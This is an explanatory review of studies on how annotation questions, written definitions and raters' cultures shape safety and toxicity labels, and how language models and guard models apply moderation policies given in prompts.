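Two people who understand a post the same way can still label it differently if they are answering different questions. One annotator might be asked whether the post contains obscene language, and another whether it breaks a forum's rule against obscene language. Logically, their answers should match, but in experiments they differ. Developers nevertheless often use labels for obscene language to train systems that detect rule violations. With a language model, a developer can define a word like "toxic" in the prompt, but the model has already learned from its training how people use the word, and its labels may follow that usage instead.

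### Facts and rule violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared the two questions directly in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They wrote four imaginary sets of rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a pet code for apartment buildings and guidelines for forum comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure or high sugar content. For each set, they took 2,000 photographs or snippets of text from existing datasets and had 20 crowdworkers label every item under each of two conditions.

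For the factual labels, workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a violation whenever a worker had ticked at least one feature. For the rule-based labels, other workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

| Rules | Average gap between conditions, in either direction | Average excess of violations under factual labels |
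|---|---|---|
| Dress code | about 10 points | under 8 points |
| School meals | about 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Pets | about 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | about 10 points | under 8 points |

The excess is the more informative figure because chance gaps go in both directions and cancel out in it. With 20 workers on each side, an item that splits people evenly would show a gap of about 13 points by chance alone. Under all four sets of rules, the factual labels produced more violations.

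The difference was largest on items that people found hard to classify. In the two conditions, 38% of the meal photographs received significantly different labels, and this rose to 63% among photographs on which at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed. Only 3.5% of forum comments received significantly different labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Telling the factual group what the features were for, for example that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", did not close it. It made no significant difference whether the rule-based question was about violation or compliance, or whether workers gave their verdict before or after their reasons. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgment could count against someone. For example, a person could get into trouble if a worker wrongly judged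 that their skirt broke the dress code, but not if the worker only got its length wrong. The researchers did not test this idea, and it fits the results poorly, because the gaps were largest for meals and dogs and smallest for clothing and comments, where a violation reflects most directly on a person.

Some of the gap may come from the way ticks were counted. Workers in the factual condition were more likely to tick 11 of the 12 features, and one tick was enough to count as a violation. Suppose that people tick each of three features 20% of the time when describing an item and 15% of the time when judging it, and that the ticks are independent. Then 49% of people tick at least one feature when describing and 39% when judging, so a 5-point difference per feature becomes a 10-point difference in violations.

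A model trained on factual labels reproduces this surplus. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label, then tested them on new items against the rule-based labels. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did when 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted. These classifiers reported more violations than people did because they had correctly learned the answers to a different question. Raising the cut-off for a violation would remove some of the false alarms, but the excess varied from rule to rule, so a developer would need some rule-based labels to know how far to raise it.

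The classifiers were small even for 2023, and the workers all came from one crowdsourcing site. But the result about people does not depend on the classifiers, and it applies to any system whose developers base verdicts on descriptions.

### Guidelines that invite opinions and guidelines that impose one

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation guidelines. Descriptive guidelines invite annotators to apply their own views, so the resulting dataset works like a survey. Prescriptive guidelines ask annotators to apply one written policy regardless of their views, as a platform's moderators do.

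If the guidelines are prescriptive, a disagreement between two annotators means that one of them made a mistake or that the policy has a gap, and the dataset's creators can fix either. If the guidelines are descriptive, the disagreement may be a difference of opinion that the dataset should keep. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset creators don't tell annotators whether to use their own opinions, then aggregate the labels as if everyone had applied the same policy.

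To illustrate, they had 60 annotators label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, in three groups of 20.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

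Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa that measures agreement among more than two raters. Only the detailed guidelines changed how people labelled the tweets. The short definition did not improve agreement, and the annotators who received it disagreed about much the same tweets as those who gave their personal opinion, so they were probably relying on their own views.

A kappa of 0.78 is evidence that the annotators applied the same policy, but not that anyone else accepts it. A model trained on prescriptive labels can therefore match its annotators closely but the wider population poorly. Descriptive labels can measure what a population thinks only if the annotators represent it, which may take dozens or hundreds of people per item.

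Balagopalan and colleagues regard both kinds of guideline as factual, because even annotators following the prescriptive guideline are asked whether a post is hate speech, not whether it breaks a rule. But checking a tweet against detailed criteria for hate speech is nearly the same task as checking it against a platform's ban, except that the first has no obvious consequence. Neither study varied both the level of detail and whether annotators expected their answers to lead to a verdict, so it's unclear whether detailed criteria would reduce the benefit of the doubt that people give.

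Vague instructions also affect what researchers count as errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) concludes that much of what looks like annotation error, by people or by language models, is ambiguity in the written rules. It recommends revising the rules after a pilot, before blaming the people or models that applied them.

### Definition-specific familiarity

A developer using a language model can skip the annotators and put the rule in the prompt. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) gives some reason to expect this to work. It found in five experiments that a rule's text and its purpose both affect some models' judgments about violations, much as they affect people's. But a model that can apply a rule may still start from its own definitions of the rule's words.

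Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured how much that starting idea matters. They tested nine instruction-tuned models on datasets of tweets, gaming chat, comments on Fox News articles and forum comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. Their companion article, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example "you are awful at this", which may be toxic under a gaming definition because it insults another player, but is not hateful under a definition of hate speech because it does not target a protected group.

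Their measure, definition-specific familiarity, estimates how close a model's own account of a category is to a dataset's definition. They compute it as follows:

1. They give the model the name of the category and ask it to describe, in its own words, what content qualifies.
2. They take the dataset's full written definition, including what does not qualify.
3. They run both texts through a sentence encoder, a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning.
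4. They calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

5. They repeat the comparison with six different encoders and average the results.

Nine models and six datasets give 54 model-dataset pairs, each with a familiarity score and an accuracy score. Accuracy here is the model's agreement with the dataset's labels when the prompt names the category but does not define it.

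Familiarity and accuracy correlate at 0.74 across all the pairs, but most of that correlation comes from differences between datasets. For six of the models, familiarity averages 0.80 on the Twitter data, where accuracy is 90%, and 0.46 on the Jigsaw forum comments, where accuracy is 71%. The Twitter data may simply be easier. Jigsaw's definition is also only one sentence, so a long description might resemble it less regardless of what the model has learned.

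The partial correlation removes these differences by subtracting each dataset's average from both figures and correlating what is left, so that each model is compared only with others on the same dataset. The result is 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). When used separately, the six encoders gave correlations between 0.30 and 0.49.

Casanova and colleagues also checked whether the better models had memorised the datasets. They gave each model the first 40% of a text and measured how closely its continuation matched the rest. After the same adjustment, three measures of this match correlated slightly negatively with accuracy (between −0.15 and −0.19), so memorisation doesn't explain why some models do better than others.

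A correlation of 0.41 means that familiarity accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy among models on the same dataset. That variation is small, since the models' average accuracies ran from 77% to 83%. Measuring familiarity could help someone choose between models before paying for any labels, but they would often still choose the less accurate one.

The correlation also does not show that a closer definition causes better labelling. A more capable model may both write a better description and label more accurately, and subtracting each dataset's average does not remove differences in general ability between models. The 54 pairs come from only nine models, so they carry less information than 54 independent observations would.

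The larger doubt is about the measure itself, which relies on what a model writes about a category. A model's description of a category can differ from how it labels posts, just as a person can give a textbook definition of hate speech and then flag every rude post. A sentence encoder may also rate two definitions as nearly identical when they differ in the clause that decides most cases, such as whether an insult has to target a group.

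### How many errors a better prompt corrects

Explaining the task better can correct some of the errors a model makes when its default idea of a category is wrong for the task. Casanova and colleagues found that new prompts corrected 34.8% of initial errors overall, a share they call the rescue rate. It ranged from 28% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44% for Mistral Small 24B.

The paper attributes this to added instructions and examples, but the figure also includes prompts with wrong definitions. The published counts imply eight new prompts for each error, and five of the eight contained another dataset's definition. In the paper's averages, adding only the correct definition changed 11.3% of all labels and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With only two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or introduces one, so about 6.5% of all labels were corrected and 4.8% became wrong. The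 corrected labels are a third of the initial errors, which is close to the pooled figure.

The 4.8% matters just as much, because a model that answered by tossing a coin would correct half of its errors but also change half of its right answers to wrong ones. Mistral Small showed a milder form of this trade-off. With one hate-speech definition, it corrected 73.7% of its errors, more than any other model, but also made 21% of its correct labels wrong.

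New prompts corrected fewer of the errors that models had made confidently. On a scale from 0 to 100, they corrected 52% of errors made with a stated confidence of 60 to 70, but only 21% of those made with a confidence above 90. Repeated prompting also corrected few errors. The researchers gave six models a few labelled examples, then the correct definition, and then a request to reconsider. After all three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of a sample of errors, and 8.5% of the confident ones. Each prompt also included the model's previous answers, which may have encouraged it to repeat them.

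Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, because the rescue rate treats every dataset label as correct, and labels may depart from the dataset's own definition. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, trained classifiers on six hate-speech datasets and used simple sentences to test whether they had learned what each definition covers. Classifiers trained on the Twitter dataset that Casanova and colleagues also used recognised incitement to violence well, but did only moderately well on incitement to hatred and insults to groups, both of which the definition includes. This may be partly due to the classifiers themselves, or the dataset may contain too few examples. But if annotators departed from the definition, a language model that followed it exactly would be marked wrong, and a better prompt would not change that.

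### Wrong definitions

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from other datasets. The narrow definitions count only attacks on people's identity, such as race or religion. The medium ones add ordinary insults and threats, and the broad ones also include rudeness or veiled hostility. The table shows averages over the nine models. A negative figure for flagging means the models flagged too few posts.

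| Definition in the prompt | Scope | Labels changed | Over- or under-flagging, in points | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | varies | 11.3% | reference | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech (Fox News) | narrow | 17.5% | −7.2 | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| Hate speech (Twitter) | narrow | 23.1% | −12.1 | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Toxicity (GameTox) | medium | 15.4% | +0.5 | 79.6% | 86.5% |
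| Offensive language (OLID) | medium | 10.9% | +5.1 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| General toxicity (Jigsaw) | broad | 9.2% | +8.8 | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity (CONDA) | broad | 13.3% | +13.1 | 76.4% | 88.5% |

The models flagged less under narrow definitions and more under broad ones, so the text of the prompt did affect their answers. But their confidence hardly changed. It averaged 87.0% when they were given no definition, and the highest confidence in the table was under a wrong definition.

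The researchers call this a failure of calibration, but they also concede that a model's confidence may only concern the label *given* the definition in the prompt. The second reading seems better, because a model asked to find hate speech is given no information that the prompt's writer wanted all rude comments. Either way, someone who pastes in the wrong policy will get confident labels, and checking the confidence scores will not reveal the mistake.

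There is no good evidence that using the Fox News definition on other datasets improved accuracy, though it did little harm. Average accuracy was 82.6% with that definition and 82.0% with the correct ones, but the first average leaves out the Fox News comments, because the definition is correct for them, and the models found those comments difficult. For the six models with separate results by dataset, accuracy with no definition was about 79.6% across all five datasets and 81.5% across the four without Fox News. With the Fox News definition, it was about 81.8% on those four.

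Some of the "wrong" definitions are also nearly right. On the Fox News comments, whose annotators were looking for hate speech, those six models scored 78.4% with the Twitter definition of hate speech and 61.6% with the gaming definition, which describes a different category. The experiment counts both definitions as wrong.

### Why models keep some errors and still follow wrong definitions

Models' labels change most when a definition is much narrower than their default idea of the category. Models do not follow wrong definitions more readily than correct ones, even though they keep most of their errors when given the correct definition and change their labels when given a wrong one. That contrast arises partly because the rescue rate is a share of errors, while the changes in the table are shares of all labels. The correct definition changed 11.3% of all labels, a larger share than two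 of the six wrong definitions changed.

A definition may mainly move a model's threshold for flagging posts, which would account for most of the rest of the puzzle. A broad definition would lower the threshold and a narrow one would raise it, so many labels would change. Moving the threshold easily corrects errors close to it. But if the model ranks a harmless post among the most harmful, no reasonable threshold will unflag it, which would explain why errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct.

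The AUC figures, which do not depend on the cut-off, support this account. AUC averaged 0.868 with no definition, 0.864 with the correct one and 0.849 with the wrong ones, so the correct definition did not bring the models' rankings closer to the annotators'. A definition can reduce a threshold difference between a model and its annotators, but in this experiment it did little to reduce boundary differences.

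The evidence is not conclusive, because two different rankings can agree equally well with the same labels. A definition of hate speech should also change the order of posts, by moving personal insults below attacks on groups. For the six models with separate figures, AUC was lowest, at 0.79, under the Twitter definition, so the order may have changed somewhat. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that changing a definition's components changed models' results, but not consistently across models and datasets.

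#### Definitions that contradict the label's name

A definition that widens or narrows "toxic" still fits the word's ordinary range of meanings. Models behave differently when the definition contradicts the word. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the definitions in three sets of rules for coding political texts, so that a prompt might give the label "rally" the definition of a march. A model that followed the prompt would then label marches as rallies.

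Mistral 7B rarely followed a new definition that conflicted with a label's original meaning. On news reports about US protests, 56% of its labels kept the original meaning and 11% followed the new definition. On sentences from party manifestos, which have 49 possible labels, the figures were 30% and 3%. The remaining answers fitted neither. In a smaller test on the manifestos, half of the labels from a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, kept the original meaning and none followed the new one. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) had found that models did worse when researchers replaced informative label names with generic ones such as "LABEL_1", because the models had been relying on the names as well as the definitions.

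Mishra and colleagues then trained two models further on the original human labels. Accuracy improved in every case, but the models' tendency to stick to the original meanings also rose, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Their tendency to follow a shuffled definition rose reliably in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 2 points, and fell in two, by 3 and 4 points. Training a model to match its annotators closely can therefore make it harder to redirect when a policy changes.

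Examples influenced the labels more than definitions did. When the researchers shuffled every definition but left the labelled examples in the prompt unchanged, Mistral's F1 score against the new meanings was about 0.02. When they relabelled the examples to match, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. Someone who updates a policy but leaves old labelled examples in the prompt may get labels that follow the old policy.

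*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) swapped the definitions of "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal" and scored models' answers against the original labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4 fell from 0.42 with the right definitions to 0.27 with swapped ones, and Llama 3 fell from 0.21 to 0.17. The researchers take such drops as a sign that models generally prioritize the prompt, but the numbers suggest that models follow it only partly at best. If GPT-4 had fully followed the swapped definitions, its score would have fallen to around zero or below.

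GPT-4 was also the only model that declined to answer when Mohammadi and colleagues gave it plainly false definitions. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and one false definition described "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true. A model can evidently detect some bad definitions, but these contradicted the labels they were supposed to define. A hate-speech policy in a prompt that needs a toxicity policy has no such visible flaw.

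### Detailed rules and newer models

The models in Casanova and colleagues' study date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Members of the research team had labelled every post under Bluesky's policy.

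Bluesky describes its labels in just 242 words. When the prompt included only these descriptions, the models flagged many more posts than the human annotators did. Adding about 1,200 words on what each label covers, with exceptions, roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and brought it closer to the human rate. Röttger's annotators similarly ignored a short definition and changed their answers only when they had detailed guidelines. For models, at least, the extra detail seems to matter more than the definition itself.

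Even with detailed rules, the models flagged many posts that annotators judged safe. In a random sample of posts, annotators judged 2.7% unsafe. They judged unsafe 55% of the posts that Gemini 3.5 flagged under the complete policy, and 31% of those that GPT-5.6 flagged. Both models detected most of the unsafe posts, but GPT-5.6 still flagged nearly twice as many posts as the annotators did. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, a company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from this reconstruction of the policy.

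Guard models are harder to adapt to a new policy than general-purpose models. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 score of 0.14 on the random posts when it used its own list, and 0.24 when the prompt contained Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy, so Meta's training seems to have made Llama Guard worse at applying a different policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a similar weakness in guard models for images, which often recognise risky content but do not reliably follow a changed policy.

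Even a long policy leaves some questions open. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines written rules for identifying when politicians claim credit. The rules did not specify whether speakers claim credit when they describe a good outcome they helped to produce, and two models appear to have applied the rules differently. On Bluesky, the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave the same label, but Qwen labelled some posts "safe" that Gemma labelled "rude". For these posts, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. When two of the researchers reviewed the posts that one model labelled "rude" and the other "safe", they agreed on which model had made the better decision in only 40% of cases.

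## Safety ratings from raters in different cultures

Annotators who understand a post equally well and answer the same question about it may still disagree because they grew up with different norms. To measure how much of the disagreement is related to culture, researchers need people from several countries to rate the same items. They also need to know the raters' age, gender and ethnicity, since a gap between US and Indian raters could exist only because one group is younger.

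Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for datasets of safety ratings from raters in different cultures. Only eight of the 1,062 candidate records they found reported both the demographics and the geography of the raters. That ratio probably exaggerates the scarcity, because a search for "culture", "dataset" and "safety" also returns papers that never collected ratings. None of the eight balanced its raters by culture, age, gender and ethnicity at once.

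### What the raters did

Four of the datasets supply most of the evidence. The counts below are those that Saakyan and colleagues worked with after excluding some raters.

| | Material | Raters | Average raters per item | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | 119 | 52 | US and India |
| D3CODE | about 4,600 texts | 4,309 | 30 | 21 countries of residence |
| CREHate | 1,580 posts | 1,039 | 26 | Australia, Singapore, South Africa, UK, US |
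| DIVE | 1,000 generated images with their prompts | 636 | 32 | UK and US residents, born in 50 countries |

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters judged the last reply on a list of specific harms, such as bias and misinformation, and gave an overall verdict. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people's answers, reproduces the overall question: "do you perceive it to be unsafe overall for any reason?" Raters could answer yes, no or unsure. Some replies were mild, such as "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

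D3CODE's raters scored how offensive they found each text. For CREHate, the five-country hate-speech dataset, Lee and colleagues took 980 posts from an existing corpus and collected the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube to represent the four countries other than the US. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues created DIVE by asking a demographically mixed pool of raters about images AI models had generated from text prompts. Saakyan and colleagues used the raters' scores for how harmful each image was to them personally.

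The remaining four datasets are harder to compare. In PRISM, people rated their own conversations with chatbots, so no two people rated the same one. In CulturalFrames, raters from each country judged a separate set of images for stereotypes. NLPositionality covers hate speech, but 97% of its raters came from one cultural zone. In Severity, people in eight countries reported how upsetting they found each of 66 kinds of harmful content.

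### The Inglehart-Welzel map

Saakyan and colleagues grouped the raters using a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It places countries according to how their residents answer the long-running World Values Survey. The map's two axes account for over 70% of the variation between countries in those answers.

The first axis runs from traditional to secular values. Traditional societies emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, and tend to reject divorce and abortion. Secular societies put less weight on all of these. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression. Survival values prioritise economic and physical security and are associated with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values include tolerance of foreigners and gay people, gender equality, environmental protection and a say in political decisions.

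Inglehart and Welzel also group countries with similar values and histories into cultural zones. The zones don't have to match geography, so the Philippines can belong to the "Latin America" zone. Splitting each axis (traditional to secular values, and survival to self-expression values) at zero gives a coarser division into four quadrants. The US is in the secular and self-expression quadrant, and India is in the traditional and survival quadrant.

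Saakyan and colleagues used the map only to sort raters, though researchers also use it to place language models' own answers. They did not know where each individual would fall on the map, so they assigned each rater a country's position. They preferred the country where the rater was born or had lived longest, and otherwise used current residence or nationality.

### What culture adds to demographics

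Some raters are stricter than others, and some items are worse than others. A multilevel model estimates both kinds of variation together with the effects of belonging to a group:

rating = overall average + demographic effects + cultural-zone effect + rater's own strictness + item's severity + remainder

The zone effect is the same for everyone in a zone. A rater's strictness is how much more harshly that person rates than others with the same background. An item's severity is how harmful people in general find it. For yes-or-no ratings, the sum without the remainder is the log-odds of an "unsafe" rating.

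Saakyan and colleagues first fitted this model with age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. In six of the eight datasets, adding cultural zones then improved the fit by more than chance would explain. The exceptions were NLPositionality, where almost all raters were in one zone, and DIVE. In DIVE, zone predicted ratings on its own but added nothing once the model included demographics, probably because ethnicity and country of birth overlap heavily among people living in the UK and US.

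Adding zones reduced the variance between raters by an average of only 4.6% across the eight datasets. Half of that average comes from CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18.5%. Raters from different countries saw different images in that dataset, so the model cannot cleanly separate stricter raters from worse images. Without CulturalFrames, the average is 2.7%.

In D3CODE, the largest dataset, raters in African-Islamic countries gave the highest scores on average and raters in Confucian countries the lowest, with a gap of 0.49 points. By the same model's estimates, two people picked at random from the same zone would differ in strictness by about 0.7 points on average. Zone accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the ratings.

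These percentages cover only threshold differences, because the zone effect adds the same amount to every item. If raters in one zone are harsher on insults to religion and raters in another are harsher on insults to gay people, that boundary difference could cancel out in the averages and leave both zone effects near zero. The multilevel results therefore show that strictness varies only a little with culture, but they don't show how much the ranking of items varies.

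Culture can also change how demographics affect ratings. Saakyan and colleagues found clear evidence of this only in D3CODE, which was also the only dataset to balance age and gender within each zone. Women gave scores 0.26 points higher than men did in English-speaking countries, but 0.28 points lower in Confucian countries. A gender-balanced pool of US raters would therefore not show a developer how women's and men's ratings differ in Japan or China.

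The results also depend on how the countries are grouped. CREHate's raters fall into only two zones, one of which combines Singapore with South Africa. Zone alone did not predict their ratings, but quadrant, which separates those two countries, did. In PRISM, zone predicted ratings, but neither quadrant nor a country's exact position on the two axes did. The zones in PRISM therefore seem to differ in something other than the values that the map measures.

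### Items that only one quadrant finds unsafe

Small average differences can still matter if they are concentrated on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if raters from exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe. They calculate a score for each item and quadrant as follows:

1. They count the "unsafe" votes in each quadrant. On most graded scales, any rating above "completely safe" counts as a vote for "unsafe".
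2. They drop any quadrant with fewer than three raters for the item, or whose raters are all of one gender or age group. Where the data allow, they also drop quadrants whose raters share one ethnicity.
3. For each remaining quadrant, they estimate H, the probability that most people in it would find the item unsafe. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every possible share of "unsafe" opinions as equally likely, and update it with the votes. If k of n raters vote "unsafe", the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and H is the part of it above one half.
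4. They multiply the quadrant's H by (1 − H) for each of the others. The item counts as culturally sensitive if the result exceeds 0.5.

One comment in D3CODE asks how many more decades it will take "for the Roman Catholic Church to wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant voted it harmful, while all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. If only these two quadrants had enough raters, the calculation is:

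- Traditional, self-expression (5 of 5): H = 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.984
- Secular, self-expression (0 of 8): H = 0.5⁹ = 0.002
- Score for the traditional, self-expression quadrant: 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.98

A majority vote would still label the comment harmless, since only 5 of these 13 raters voted "harmful". The votes do not show how strongly those five objected, because any rating above "completely safe" counted as a "harmful" vote.

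One post in CREHate congratulated Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality". Of the 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant, 11 called it harmful, but only one of the five from the secular, survival quadrant did. The score for these two quadrants alone is about 0.86.

Between 11% and 14% of items in the four main datasets were culturally sensitive, and the average over six datasets was 10.5%. (PRISM and CulturalFrames lack ratings of the same items from different quadrants.) The rate falls to 3.4% if the score must exceed 0.7, and to 0.4% if it must exceed 0.9. In D3CODE, about three of 4,453 items scored above 0.95, so the comment about the Catholic Church is an extreme case.

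### How much of the 10% reflects culture

Small groups of raters will sometimes disagree by chance. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge on their companion website that each quadrant has few raters per item, but they do not estimate, in the paper or its appendix, how many items would count as culturally sensitive if culture made no difference.

Suppose that two groups of three raters come from the same population, half of which finds an item unsafe. Under their formula, the item counts as culturally sensitive if the "unsafe" votes in the two groups are three against none, three against one, or two against none. These outcomes make up 14 of the 64 equally likely patterns of votes, or 22%. The table gives the chance rate for other cases, including groups of five and eight like those that rated the comment about the Church.

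| Share of the population that finds the item unsafe | Two groups of three | Groups of five and eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 23% |
| 20% | 11% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 4% | 1% |

Chance could therefore produce a considerable part of the 10%, particularly in datasets with many items that people disagree on. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 reduces the problem, but two groups of three from an evenly split population would still pass about 3% of the time. A better check would be to shuffle the quadrant labels among the raters many times and count the culturally sensitive items in each shuffle, as Sabadin and colleagues did with languages.

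Chance cannot explain all of the disagreement, however. In DICES, where the two quadrants are India and the US, 107 conversations were unsafe only to Indian raters and 23 only to US raters. If the two groups were alike, chance would have produced similar numbers. DICES also has the most raters per quadrant of the four main datasets, and it had the highest rate at the 0.7 cut-off (7.5%).

The imbalance in DICES looks mostly like a threshold difference. By the paper's estimates, most Indian raters would call 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe, and most US raters would call 127 unsafe. If the two groups ranked the conversations identically and the Indian raters were just stricter, every conversation that most US raters called unsafe would also be unsafe to most Indian raters. The 23 exceptions may reflect boundary differences or chance.

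Similarly, in D3CODE, the quadrant whose raters found the largest share of items unsafe also had the most items that it alone found unsafe.

| Quadrant in D3CODE | Items with enough raters | Share found unsafe | Found unsafe by this quadrant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, survival | 4,430 | 60% | 289 |
| Traditional, self-expression | 2,547 | 51% | 58 |
| Secular, self-expression | 4,406 | 48% | 126 |
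| Secular, survival | 1,265 | 37% | 12 |

The secular, survival quadrant had enough raters for fewer than a third of the items, so its low count partly reflects thin coverage.

#### What the rate leaves out

An item counts only if raters in exactly one quadrant find it unsafe. If raters in both traditional quadrants object to an image and raters in both secular quadrants do not, the image is not counted, although a rater pool from secular countries would label it safe. The 10% could therefore understate cultural disagreement, even though chance raises it.

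Saakyan and colleagues call the 10% a false negative rate, and their conclusion refers to 10% of *unsafe* items, but it is a share of all items. The difference is large in DICES. A pool of only US raters would label as safe 107 of the 223 conversations that most Indian raters would call unsafe. That is 48% of those 223, but only 11% of all the conversations. The 48% would matter more to Indian users of a system trained on US labels.

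Treating an item as unsafe whenever one quadrant objects would also cause problems. It would hold everyone to the standard of whichever quadrant is strictest about that item, and Saakyan and colleagues point out that it could make models refuse too much or censor legitimate speech.

The quadrants also correspond only loosely to cultures. In DICES each quadrant contains one country, as do two of the three in CREHate (Singapore and South Africa). Elsewhere a quadrant can combine countries from zones as different as the Confucian and Orthodox European. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the map ignores differences within countries and may stigmatise poorer countries. A disagreement between US and Indian raters might come from religion or family norms, but it might just as easily come from how each group reads casual English or what it expects of a chatbot.

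### Language models as stand-ins for cultural groups

Recruiting raters in many countries is expensive, so developers may want to have a language model predict their judgments instead. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on DICES, CREHate and D3CODE. They trained two, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B, on the majority judgments of raters in each quadrant. They gave the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, definitions of the map's values and asked how a rater from each quadrant would judge each item.

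All four beat a baseline that always answers "unsafe" on DICES and CREHate. They did not consistently beat it on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets that covers all four quadrants. They were weakest on the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression quadrant, which have the fewest raters in the data. The larger of the two trained models was not clearly better than the smaller one.

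The baseline may make the models look worse on D3CODE than they are. The measure was F1, which counts correctly identified unsafe items but not correctly identified safe ones. If a share p of items is unsafe, a baseline that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), which is about 0.30 on DICES, where few conversations are unsafe, and 0.65 on D3CODE. If half the items were unsafe, a model that correctly judged 65% of the safe items and 65% of the unsafe ones would have an F1 of 0.65, below the baseline's 0.67, even though the baseline doesn't distinguish safe items from unsafe ones.

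The quadrants' judgments are also uncertain, since some are based on three votes. It is hard to know how well a model could predict them without knowing how well a second group of raters from the same quadrant would. The two prompted models were small and ran at low reasoning effort. The prompt described abstract combinations of values that few people identify with, and it never named a country. The results are a good reason not to replace raters with models like these, but they provide little evidence about how a leading model would do if asked specifically about Indian raters.

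Even a model that predicts the majority's answer correctly may misjudge how much people agree. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) compared models' answers with World Values Survey answers from ten countries, using a method from anthropology that estimates how far members of a group share one set of beliefs. The models' answers often showed either no coherent consensus or far more agreement than exists among people in the country. A developer who replaced 50 Indian raters with 50 simulated ones might see near-unanimity on a question that divides Indians.

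#### Flagging disputed items

Models did better at finding items that need human raters from several cultures. Saakyan and colleagues trained DeBERTa and Gemma to distinguish all 485 culturally sensitive items in D3CODE from an equal number that every quadrant judged safe. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71, compared with 0.67 for always answering "sensitive". Only Gemma's advantage over this baseline was statistically significant.

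That is a small advantage, but it could save work. Suppose a classifier catches 72% of the sensitive items and wrongly flags 28% of the others. If 11% of items are sensitive, it flags about a third of the dataset, and about a quarter of the flagged items are sensitive. Human raters could then find nearly three-quarters of the sensitive items by rating only the flagged third.

This estimate is probably optimistic, because the test left out items that every quadrant judged unsafe and items that divide people within each quadrant. The classifiers may have learned to recognise anything that is not plainly safe. This fits another result, in which models trained to separate sensitive from safe items could also separate unsafe from safe ones, but models trained only on unsafe and safe items could not pick out the sensitive ones. Classifiers trained on D3CODE also failed to find the sensitive items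 in CREHate or DICES, so a developer with a new kind of content would first have to pay for ratings from several cultures.

The failure to carry over from clear cases to disputed ones is a concern for guard models. Developers who keep only the items on which annotators agree, to get clean labels, may produce a model that handles obvious harm well but has learned little about the content on which cultures differ.

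### Moral values behind the country differences

Country may predict ratings mainly because it is a rough guide to what people care about. D3CODE makes it possible to test this, because its raters also filled in a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. Raters' individual moral concerns, especially care and purity (also called sanctity), partly explained the regional differences in what they found offensive. People who put great weight on care or purity tend to take offence wherever they live, and they are more common in regions where raters take more offence.

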